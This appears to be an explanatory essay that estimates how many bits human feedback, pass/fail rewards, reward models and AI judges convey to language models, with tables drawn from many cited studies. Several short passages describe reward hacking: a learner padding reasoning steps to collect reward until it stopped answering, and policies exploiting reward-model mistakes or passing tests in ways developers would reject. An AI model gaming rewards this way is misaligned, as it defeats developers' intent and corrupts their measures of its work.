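p = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73 percent between two raters implies that each rater errs 16 percent of the time, which gives a capacity of 0.37 bits. The error rate is lower than the 27 percent disagreement rate because only one of the two raters is wrong in each disagreement. Using 27 percent as the error rate would understate the capacity as 0.16 bits.

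Recent datasets include agreement rates for several kinds of judgment. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts compared finished work from their own occupation. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 preference judgments. For *MKA* (2026), raters decided whether an AI system's work met specific criteria, such as containing the right computed value.

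| Judgment | Agreement | Implied error rate | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Preference labels (*TaP*) | nearly 80% | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Factual criteria (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 0.001 | 0.99 |

*TaP* also gives a range of 60 to 75 percent for comparison, which corresponds to 0.15 to 0.40 bits. The worked example's 0.37 bits falls within that range, so it is a reasonable value for preferences. People are far more reliable when they only have to check a fact, but someone must first decide which facts matter.

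The agreement rate also gives a minimum for how many extra labels the learner needs to offset the noise. *CoAct* (2026) uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels determines a model's parameters. Flipping labels at random with probability p leaves at most (1 − 2p)² of that information. By the formula for agreement, (1 − 2p)² equals 2A − 1, or 0.46 at 73 percent agreement. The learner then needs at least 2.2 times as many labels as it would without the flips.

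The calculation of capacity from agreement rests on several assumptions:

- Raters err independently. If they share a misconception, they agree on wrong answers, and the formula gives too high a capacity.
- Errors are equally likely whichever answer is true. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75 percent of one set of judgments, which by the formula would mean 0.91 bits per label. But both gave the same answer almost every time, and with those habits they would have agreed 97.77 percent of the time by chance. The entropy of their labels averages less than 0.1 bits, so they can't carry more than that.
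- All pairs are equally difficult. Suppose half are obvious and people guess on the rest. They then agree 75 percent of the time, and the formula gives 0.40 bits. A learner that can recognize the obvious pairs gets 0.5 bits per label on average. One that can't must treat every label as 25 percent likely to be wrong, and gets 0.19.
- The agreement rate covers all the answers people gave. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even these differed widely. They report an agreement score of 0.89 out of 1 for what remained. Selection of this kind can create agreement from nothing: with yes/no answers, any five raters include three who agree, even if all five flip coins.

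### Ties, strengths and ratings

A third option, "about the same", raises the maximum a comparison can carry from 1 bit to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Ties made up 31 percent of the votes that Xing analyzed from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Suppose people see no difference in 31 percent of pairs and choose the worse output in 10 percent of the rest. If they have to choose, they guess on the ties, and a label carries 0.23 bits about which output is better. If they can report a tie, the learner can set those pairs aside, and the average rises to 0.37 bits per comparison.

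Asking how much better one output is than another helps less. Wang and colleagues used a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, which allows up to log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. In the repeated comparisons from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called an answer much better preferred it again 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those who had called it slightly better. These rates imply 0.38 and 0.13 bits about the direction of the person's opinion, for an average of 0.282 bits. Without the strength ratings, the same choices carry 0.278 bits. The sample is small, but the ratings seem to add almost nothing about which answer a person prefers. They do add some information about the size of the difference.

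A rating scale asks for an absolute judgment, in which a person assigns a single item to a category without another item to compare it with. Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956) treated the person making such judgments as a communication channel. As an experimenter uses more stimuli, the person starts to confuse them, and the transmitted information levels off at what Miller called the observer's channel capacity. For stimuli that vary in only one respect, such as the size of a shape, people can distinguish about seven levels, or about 2.8 bits, so a hundred-point scale would not make those judgments any finer.

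A scale from 1 to 5 can carry at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* gives a standard formula for a choice among N options that is right with probability P:

log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P)/(N − 1))

By this formula, a rater who assigns the right number 50 to 60 percent of the time conveys 0.32 to 0.55 bits. The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. Real raters probably miss by one point more often than by three, which makes their ratings more informative. But strict and lenient raters give different numbers to the same output, which makes a rating less informative about the target.

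### Choosing among several outputs

A person's choice of the best of four outputs can carry at most 2 bits. Suppose one output is better than each of the others by 1.66, the difference at which people pick the better of two outputs 84 percent of the time. The usual model of choice predicts that they pick the best of four 64 percent of the time, because there are three others to pick by mistake. By the formula for N options, the choice then carries 0.48 bits, about 30 percent more than a comparison of two, although the person has to read twice as much.

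There are k! ways to rank k outputs, so a ranking carries at most log₂ k! bits. This is 4.6 bits for four outputs and 18.5 bits for nine. A ranking of nine outputs implies 36 pairwise preferences, but many of them follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the preference for A over C adds no information.

Noise also reduces the number of bits a ranking carries. Five comparisons are enough to put four outputs in order. If a person sorts them by making five comparisons that each carry 0.37 bits, the ranking carries at most 1.8 bits, by the data processing inequality.

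### Demonstrations, corrections and text

A person can also show the learner what to do, for instance by writing an example answer. Zheng and Meister, who study human information rates, put the entropy of English text at about 1 bit per character. A 100-word answer has about 500 characters, so its entropy is about 500 bits.

Most of the bits in a 500-bit written demonstration carry no information about the target. Even someone who knew the person's values perfectly couldn't predict the exact wording, since the person would have been happy with many other answers. Suppose the acceptable answers make up one in a thousand of those the learner considered possible, and the person picked one of them at random. The demonstration then carries log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits about the target, and the other 490 describe an arbitrary choice among acceptable answers. If the learner already knew that the person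 would want an answer of this kind, the demonstration carries even less information about the target.

*Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using one video and some human feedback. A video file contains millions of bits, but hardly any of them concern the movement the robot should learn. When the video showed a human doing the backflip, it was also unclear which robot posture corresponded to each human posture.

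A correction is a change to the learner's own draft. If a person replaces one word in a 200-word draft, and each word has 50 plausible replacements, there are 10,000 possible corrections, so the correction can carry up to about 13 bits. If the person would have liked 1,000 of them equally well, it carries log₂(10,000/1,000), or about 3.3 bits.

A written critique can give the reason for a choice. Wang and colleagues asked annotators for justifications of 10 to 50 words, which have an entropy of roughly 50 to 250 bits. But the number of distinct reasons may be small. In one experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model reduced the differences between preferred and rejected answers to twelve features, such as how relevant the personal information was. A learner gains at most 3.6 bits beyond the choice itself from a critique that only identifies which of the twelve features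 decided it.

A statement of principles applies to many cases at once. A thousand words have an entropy of about 5,000 bits. Suppose all that matters is which 12 criteria they select from 1,000 that the learner already understands, and which of seven levels of importance they give each one. Selecting the criteria takes 91 bits and assigning the levels takes 34, for a total of 125.

Two experiments indicate how well people's choices can be predicted from written criteria that language models derived from earlier human comparisons. The weighted features in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8 percent of clear preferences, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model judging without them, which raises the information about each new choice from about 0.03 to 0.16 bits. The criteria that Lv and colleagues generated for individual questions predicted the preferred report 65.7 percent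 of the time, which corresponds to 0.07 bits. Criteria written by people might do better or worse.

The table collects the ceilings and realistic figures. Those for comparisons rest on measured agreement, and the others are estimates from the worked examples.

| Form of feedback | Ceiling in bits | Realistic figure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two outputs | 1 | 0.15–0.5 |
| Comparison with a tie option | 1.58 | about 0.4 |
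| Comparison with six steps of strength | 2.58 | slightly more than a plain comparison |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Best of four outputs | 2 | about 0.5 |
| Ranking of four outputs | 4.6 | up to 1.8 |
| Correction of one word in a 200-word draft | 13 | about 3 |
| Critique of 10 to 50 words | 50–250 | up to 4, plus the choice |
| Model answer of 100 words | 500 | about 10 |
| Statement of principles of 1,000 words | 5,000 | about 100 |

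### Ten bits per second

Human behavior also conveys information at only about 10 bits per second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of decades of measurements. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second, which is 10 bits per second at 1 bit per character. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded looked at the cube for 5.5 seconds and memorized one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, a rate of 12 bits per second. The review's other figures range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects.

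The estimate covers only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, while pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't, because the text stays the same.

Neuroscientists have mostly questioned how widely the estimate applies. Anthony Zador told Scientific American that the limit is "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation". Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that rates could be much higher for unconscious processes such as walking, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The brain implant company Paradromics calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, sampled 10 times a second. It treats the joints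 as independent and counts every difference in posture, whether or not it serves a purpose, and Zheng and Meister would count much of that variation as noise.

The dispute has little bearing on human feedback, because people give feedback by deliberate choice and their speed rarely limits how much the learner takes in. The experts in *GDPval* took more than an hour on average for each comparison. At 10 bits per second, a person could convey 36,000 bits in an hour, but the comparison conveys about a third of a bit. The experts spend the hour examining the work, and their answer leaves out nearly everything they found. *GDPval* also asked them for detailed written justifications, which preserve more of it.

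### Budgets for three projects

The simplest upper bound on the information in a whole dataset of human feedback is the number of bits needed to record people's choices. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses this bound. The channel capacity of each choice gives a tighter one.

In the best-known early experiment, from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. They answered 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. Those answers carry at most 900 bits. If 16 percent were wrong, they carry about 330 bits, the entropy of about 66 words of English. Other behaviors in the paper took 800 and about 1,300 comparisons.

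Later work shows that 900 was not a minimum. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the same kind of robot a double backflip with 300 comparisons, which carry at most 300 bits. Its reward model took whole sequences of movement as input, so it could track the number of rotations. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the user also obtained a double backflip, from 1,032 preferences given in 34 minutes. That number isn't comparable with the other two, because the user compared groups of attempts and each comparison generated several preferences. For example, dividing ten attempts into the five better and the five worse implies 25 preferences. There are only 252 ways to divide them, so the division carries at most 8 bits.

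The dataset of Lv and colleagues contains 5,651 pairs of research reports, and at least three experts judged each pair. Assuming three independent judgments per pair at the agreement rate the researchers found, the labels carry about 3,800 bits. For training, the researchers recorded only the majority verdict, which reduces the total to about 3,400 bits. The same number of judgments would have carried about 5,700 bits if each had been made on a different pair.

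Repeated labels are more useful to a developer who wants to know how opinions are divided. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs. These 12,500 labels carry at most 500 bits about which response in each pair is better, however reliable the raters are. The same number of labels on different pairs, with a 16 percent error rate, would carry about 4,600 bits. But the repeated labels also show whether people split 13 to 12 or 20 to 5 on a pair, which a single label can't.

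*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a much larger dataset collected at Meta from 3,603 people in five countries. It contains 233,319 choices of the best of four responses. Each choice carries at most two bits, so the ceiling is about 467,000 bits, or 58 kilobytes. At 0.48 bits per choice, the total is about 112,000 bits. Annotators also explained 44 percent of their choices, and if each explanation added just one bit about the target, the explanations would carry almost as much as the choices do at that rate.

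These bits describe many people. The median annotator made 67 choices, which at 0.48 bits each come to 32 bits about that person's preferences. To learn more about an individual, a model has to rely on what that person has in common with others.

The number of bits a judgment carries about a particular value depends on the responses people can choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that when language models generated four responses in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. A choice among four responses that all reflect secular values carries no information about whether the person would have preferred a traditional one. When the researchers asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, the average rose to 60 percent. They then trained models on simulated choices that favored one value at a time. The trained models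 reflected the favored value better than the original model about half the time, close to chance, when the choices were among the usual responses, and about 70 to 90 percent of the time when they were among the more diverse ones.

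## Learning from one reward per episode

How much a model can learn from one reward for a whole episode depends on how predictable that reward was. If another model assigns the reward, the amount also depends on where that model's standards came from.

### The entropy of a pass or fail

Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods to train language models on such rewards. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt earns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. When all the attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

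If the model passes with probability p, the reward carries at most H₂(p) bits, the binary entropy of p. This is 1 bit when p is 50 percent, 0.47 bits when p is 10 or 90 percent, and 0.08 bits when p is 1 or 99 percent.

In supervised learning, the model sees a correct answer instead. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) shows, for a simplified task, that such an example carries log₂ (1/p) bits, the same formula as for the written demonstrations above. The harder the problem is for the model, the more the two methods differ:

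| Pass rate | Bits in a pass/fail reward | Bits in a correct example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 20 |

The AI researcher Rishabh Agarwal objected that a reward confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than one confirming a one-in-ten solution. The rarer success does carry 20 bits. But unless a teacher supplies the solution, the model needs about a million attempts to find it, and each failure carries almost no information, so the average is 0.00002 bits per attempt.

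A model with a pass rate of one in 100,000 has to improve about 10,000-fold, to roughly one in ten, before a reward carries half a bit. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that can already solve some of the problems.

Rewards for several attempts at the same problem can also carry overlapping information. In the simplified task, each problem has a single correct answer and each attempt ends in a guess. With 32 attempts, the rewards can only show which of at most 32 guesses was correct, or that none was. Those 33 possibilities amount to about 5 bits, compared with 32 bits for 32 unrelated rewards. The limit is higher for tasks with many acceptable answers.

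### Why a large gradient carries so little

The gradient, which tells the algorithm how to change the model, has one number for every parameter. In *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, John Schulman answered the objection that the gradient might therefore hold much more than one bit.

In the basic policy-gradient method, the gradient is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction is the change that would make the attempt more probable, and it depends only on the model and the attempt. Anyone who knew these two could reconstruct the whole gradient after learning a single number, the advantage. The data processing inequality then gives

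I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

where G is the gradient, A is the advantage, R is the unknown reward function (the rule that assigns rewards to attempts), and the history is everything that happened earlier in training. If the advantage can take B different values, the gradient carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward function, however many parameters the model has. This is the capacity bound again, with the reward function as the target, and Schulman notes the similarity to Raginsky and Rakhlin's analysis of optimization.

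The argument covers only what a model learns from its reward. A program that fails may also print an error message, and a model trained to predict such messages could learn much more from each episode. Thinking Machines therefore says the figure of one bit per episode may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

### Bits per token

In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a language model learns from every token it predicts. Toby Ord compared the two stages in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a token can carry at most about 16 bits. The limit falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. For most of pretraining, the model predicts text well enough that a token carries only about 3 bits.

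The reasoning models of 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens before giving an answer, so a pass/fail reward gave them less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an episode takes about a million tokens, which means less than 1 bit per million. By these figures, pretraining offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning, and up to several million times as much on the longest tasks.

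As a check on the 3 bits, Ord divides his estimate of GPT-4's size, 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens. His estimate assumes each of the model's 10¹² parameters holds about 30 bits. Experiments that Thinking Machines cites found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would allow only 0.2 bits per token. Even then, pretraining would provide thousands of times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

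Ord adds that these are upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the available information, and that some bits are worth more than others. Much of the information in a text concerns its exact wording, which may be of little use, whereas a correct pass/fail reward is entirely about whether the attempt succeeded. A few bits of this kind may be enough if a pretrained model is already close to doing what the developer wants, but they would not be enough to teach it a language from scratch. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they train on but adds less to their general abilities.

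*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that learns from example solutions can't tell which of their features matter, so it has to learn the arbitrary ones too. A model that learns from rewards makes many attempts at each problem. Features that help it succeed repeatedly occur with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. If this is right, a model should be able to store what it learns from rewards in far fewer parameters than what it learns from examples.

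### How little a model has to store

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a model without changing its original parameters. It adds a correction to each of the model's weight matrices, and each correction is the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a correction of rank 1 has 8,192 trainable parameters, while the full matrix has 16.8 million. Together, the corrections are called an adapter.

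Schulman's team trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carry at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, enough to store about 6 million bits. The team therefore expected the adapter to do as well as full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 8 billion parameters. Across a range of learning rates, the two methods reached the same peak accuracy. When the team instead trained models on large sets of example answers, low-rank adapters did worse than full fine-tuning, apparently because they lacked the capacity to store enough of the information.

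The estimate of 320,000 bits is generous. If the only unknown is which final answer is correct, 32 attempts reveal at most 5 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits in total.

Morris and colleagues went much further with TinyLoRA, which also leaves the model's parameters unchanged but builds its corrections from the model's own weight matrices and a set of fixed random matrices. Training sets only a few multipliers, which can be shared across the whole model. With 13 multipliers of 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

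They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They report that its accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent with 13 trained parameters and to 95 percent with 120. Supervised training on example solutions reached only 83 and 84 percent with the same numbers of parameters.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In a table in the same paper, which covers models trained on harder problems, the untrained model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version scores 91.8 percent. The table lists 76.0 percent as the untrained score of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Differences in prompt format can cause such large gaps. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that two related Qwen models did much worse when the prompt followed the official chat format, so their starting accuracy was probably underestimated.

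The table shows a larger effect on harder tests. Average accuracy on six sets of math problems rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 parameters (26 bytes) and to 55.2 percent with full fine-tuning. Training the 13 parameters thus produced about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

### Two limits on the same training run

The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes through the collection. The resulting 90,000 episodes could carry at most 90,000 bits. The average reward has an entropy of at most 0.80 bits at a pass rate of 76 percent and at most 0.44 bits at 91 percent, so the total was probably between 39,000 and 72,000 bits, or lower.

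The trained model could keep only 208 of those bits, because anyone with the original model and the fixed matrices can reproduce it from 208 bits. Every training run has a signal limit (the bits the rewards offer) and a storage limit (the bits the update can hold), and the final model can have learned no more from its rewards than the smaller of the two. The signal limit was smaller in Schulman's experiment, while the storage limit was smaller in the 13-parameter experiment, by a factor of several hundred if each episode counts as a full bit.

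In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) measured how much they could compress such updates in other fields. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using 102,400 episodes for each field. They then trained a much smaller adapter to imitate each trained copy token by token, and rounded each of the adapter's 3,984 parameters to one of five values. The compressed models kept 84 to 97 percent of the trained copies' accuracy and beat the untrained model in all four fields.

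| Training run | Most bits the rewards could carry | Size of the update in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Math, rank-1 adapter (Thinking Machines) | 320,000 | about 6 million |
| Math, 13 parameters (Morris and colleagues) | 90,000 | 208 |
| Mathematics (Zhu and colleagues) | 102,400 | 7,726 |
| Programming (Zhu and colleagues) | 102,400 | 3,426 |
| General knowledge (Zhu and colleagues) | 102,400 | 3,710 |
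| Database queries (Zhu and colleagues) | 162,000 | 7,987 |

The figure for database queries is higher because the reward there had three possible values. In all four fields, the model could store what it had learned in less than 8 percent of the bits its rewards could have carried. But finding the solution took more capacity than storing it. In mathematics, training the small adapter directly on rewards worked less well than training a large one and then compressing it.

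The success of small adapters does not prove that rewards carry few bits. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a student project at Stanford, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on math problems with rewards given per answer, per reasoning step or per token. If the adapter had to grow with the number of bits, a rank-1 adapter should have fallen short when every token was rewarded. Over 54 runs, rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with every kind of reward. With one reward per answer, the accuracies were 55.0 and 55.3 percent.

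Gernitis concludes that the required adapter size depends on how training unfolds and has little to do with information. However, each run had only 1,600 episodes of up to 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens. By the project's rough estimates, a rank-1 adapter could hold between 0.3 and 3.4 million bits. At one bit per token, even the densest reward may have supplied too little information to fill the adapter.

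### Improvement from random rewards

A model can even improve when its rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded attempts at random. They proved that such a reward has zero mutual information with the attempt's correctness. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training.

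At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by an average of 4.3. The next version, trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, started at 13.5 percent. Random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs reached between 59 and 77.5 percent. The effect of random rewards was unreliable across twelve versions from this later stage, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

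Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities the model already had but seldom used. The prompt brings out useful behavior, and random updates sometimes reinforce it. To test the role of the prompt, they replaced the math problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent in some runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

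A developer who did eight of these random training runs, tested all the resulting models and kept the best would add at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about correctness. Those three bits could be the difference between a model that solves 77.5 percent of the problems and one that has hardly improved. How much a model improves is therefore a poor measure of how many bits it received.

Researchers disagree about the cause of these gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a set of competition problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but did little for Llama models. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. It could complete 54.6 percent of them when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains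 to a detail of the training algorithm that favors what the model already tends to do, or to the strength of the starting model. Prior exposure can't fully explain the gains, because Mao and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems artificially.

The 13-parameter result also comes from a Qwen model, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to do equally well. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. If so, most of the information came from S, which in the capacity bound stands for what the learner knew beforehand.

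### Richer rewards

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per episode, but a developer can choose other rewards. A score with 8 levels can carry 3 bits, and one stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. With a separate yes/no reward for each of T tokens, the limit rises to T bits per episode. *sft v rl* gives an example that reaches this limit, in which the correct answer is a string of T random binary digits and the learner finds out which of its own digits are right.

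In that case, whoever gives the rewards knows the correct answer. Gernitis's per-step rewards came from a scoring model that had no access to the answer and only estimated whether each step looked promising. At first, accuracy rose from 37.5 percent to about 48 percent. But the learner could collect more reward by writing more steps, so its solutions grew until they reached the length limit. It stopped giving final answers, and accuracy fell to zero. The per-token rewards came from a larger model, which also had no access to the answers, and raised accuracy to 43 percent. The single reward for a correct final answer raised accuracy the most, to 52 percent.

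More frequent rewards give the learner more information about the scorer. Whether they also give it more information about the target depends on what the scorer knows.

### Reward models and AI judges

When a reward model assigns the rewards, it is the unknown reward function in Schulman's argument. The policy can learn about the reward model from millions of episodes. But like the artificial comparisons discussed earlier, the rewards add no information about people's values beyond what came from the human labels and the reward model's pretraining.

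Suppose the reward model and the policy start from the same pretrained model, whose knowledge is S. People then provide n comparisons with a capacity of C bits each, and the policy trains for N episodes with B possible rewards. Its information about the target V is limited by

I(V; π) ≤ I(V; S) + min(nC, N log₂ B)

The first limit, nC, is the one derived earlier for comparisons. The second holds because each reward adds at most log₂ B bits. With 10,000 comparisons at 0.366 bits each, the labels contribute at most 3,660 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained for 5.3 million episodes. A policy trained for that many episodes on pass/fail rewards from the reward model could receive up to 5.3 million bits about the reward model, but no more than 3,660 bits about people's values beyond what S contained. With 1,000 episodes, it could receive at most 1,000 bits.

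The remaining bits describe quirks of the reward model, including its mistakes, which the policy may learn to exploit. More episodes cannot correct those mistakes.

Automatic checks have the same limitation. Software tests reflect what the developer wanted only as far as the developer wrote it into them. If a program can pass the tests by doing something the developer would reject, a million more passing results won't reveal the problem.

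Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that evaluate outputs according to written instructions. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 words of principles and has a judge compare a million pairs of outputs. The principles have an entropy of about 5,000 bits, of which perhaps 125 matter, as estimated earlier. The judge's verdicts follow from the principles, the outputs and the judge's training, so they add no further human information. If the judge was trained on more text than the learner, its verdicts may give the learner new information about what people want, but that information also came from people, through the text the judge was trained on.

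An AI judge can still be very useful. Mao and colleagues point out that a math problem determines its answer, so in Shannon's sense someone who has the problem gains no information from being told the answer, even though working it out can be hard. They use a measure called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a limited class of predictors can use. Unlike mutual information, it can increase through computation. A judge performs such computation when it applies the principle "admit uncertainty" to 100,000 drafts, turning a general rule into verdicts on particular sentences, which a policy can learn from more easily.

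The judge cannot supply information that is missing from both its principles and its training. Suppose neither indicates whether a particular user wants an assistant to correct their grammar without being asked. The judge may still favor one answer, and a million verdicts would train the policy to follow that preference consistently, but they would carry no information about what the user wants. A single reply from the user, with a 16 percent chance of error, would carry 0.37 bits.

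## How many bits a description of human values needs

At 0.366 bits per comparison, a learner needs at least 55 comparisons to identify a 20-bit target and about 2.7 million to identify a million-bit one. The people in the backflip experiment made 900 comparisons in less than an hour. At that pace, one person could make 55 comparisons in a few minutes, but 2.7 million would take about 3,000 hours. Nobody knows how many bits a description of human values needs. The number depends on what the learner already knows and how closely the description has to match the target.

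### The cost of a target

Specifying a target takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the learner gave it before any feedback. If p is one in a million, that is about 20 bits. The average over all possible targets, weighted by p, is the entropy of the prior.

The learner has to raise the target's probability from p to almost 1. Suppose a question splits the probability evenly between two answers and people answer correctly 84 percent of the time. A correct answer multiplies the target's probability by 0.84/0.5 = 1.68, a gain of 0.75 bits. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.16/0.5 = 0.32, a loss of 1.64 bits. The average gain is 0.84 × 0.75 − 0.16 × 1.64 ≈ 0.37 bits, which is the capacity of one answer.

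Two learners can need different numbers of bits to identify the same target. In the earlier example, a person objects to 10 of 1,000 topics, and a learner that assigns equal probability to all sets of 10 needs 78 bits to identify the right one. A learner that can already narrow the 10 topics to a certain list of 50 needs only 33 bits, which lowers the minimum number of comparisons from 213 to 91. But a learner that gives the true target a probability of zero can never identify it, because no evidence can raise that probability.

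A million bits is the entropy of about 200,000 words of English, and nine times the estimated information content of the Community Alignment dataset.

### The thesis that human values are complex

A learner that knows nothing about people could still use a prior that favors targets with short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose the learner gives each program of L bits a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for every bit. A target whose shortest program has K bits then costs at most K bits. (For the probabilities to add up to no more than 1, no program may be the beginning of another.)

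Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Its values in two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but this number can be large. In a language with a built-in command for "what people want", human values would have a complexity of a few bits, because the language itself would contain the description.

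The best-known claim that a description of human values is long comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. In *Complexity of value* (last updated in 2016), he considers a programmer who wants to write an AI that does the right things "without further looking at humans". His thesis is that the AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, and that an AI built to want something simple would not do acceptably right things. He describes what people want AIs to want as complicated "in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense".

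The condition about not looking at humans matters because an AI that can keep observing people could start from a short instruction to find out what they want. The article accordingly denies only that there is a simple "non-meta" solution. The AI still needs the same number of bits in the end, but they come from later observations instead of the programmer, and the capacity bound limits how fast comparisons can supply them. Yudkowsky also gives no number for "large". If it means the 5,000 bits in a thousand words of principles, 14,000 comparisons could be enough, but if it means billions of bits, no realistic number of comparisons would be.

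An older wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, also called *Complexity of value*, adds that value is fragile, meaning that losing even a small part of what people care about could lead to results most of them would find unacceptable. An AI with every human value except the desire for novelty might create a future in which people replay one optimal experience forever. The entry compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't reach someone who is 90 percent similar to your friend. Ten digits hold about 33 bits, and a caller who has only 30 of them doesn't have enough to reach the friend.

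### Targets that may be slightly wrong

Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon published in 1959, gives the number of bits a receiver needs if its reconstruction of a message may be somewhat wrong. The theory requires a distortion measure, a rule for how bad each error is. For a target V and a permitted average distortion D, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the smallest I(V; V̂) among all reconstructions V̂ with an average distortion of at most D

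Channel capacity is calculated by fixing the channel and finding the input distribution that gets the most information through it. To calculate R(D), one instead fixes the source and finds the channel that conveys the least information while keeping average distortion within D.

Suppose the target is a million independent yes/no values, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the distortion D is the share the learner gets wrong. Then R(D) is 1 − H₂(D) bits per value.

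| Share of values wrong | Bits needed | Minimum number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 2.7 million |
| 1% | 919,000 | 2.5 million |
| 5% | 714,000 | 2.0 million |
| 10% | 531,000 | 1.5 million |
| 16% | 366,000 | 1.0 million |
| 25% | 189,000 | 516,000 |
| 40% | 29,000 | 79,000 |

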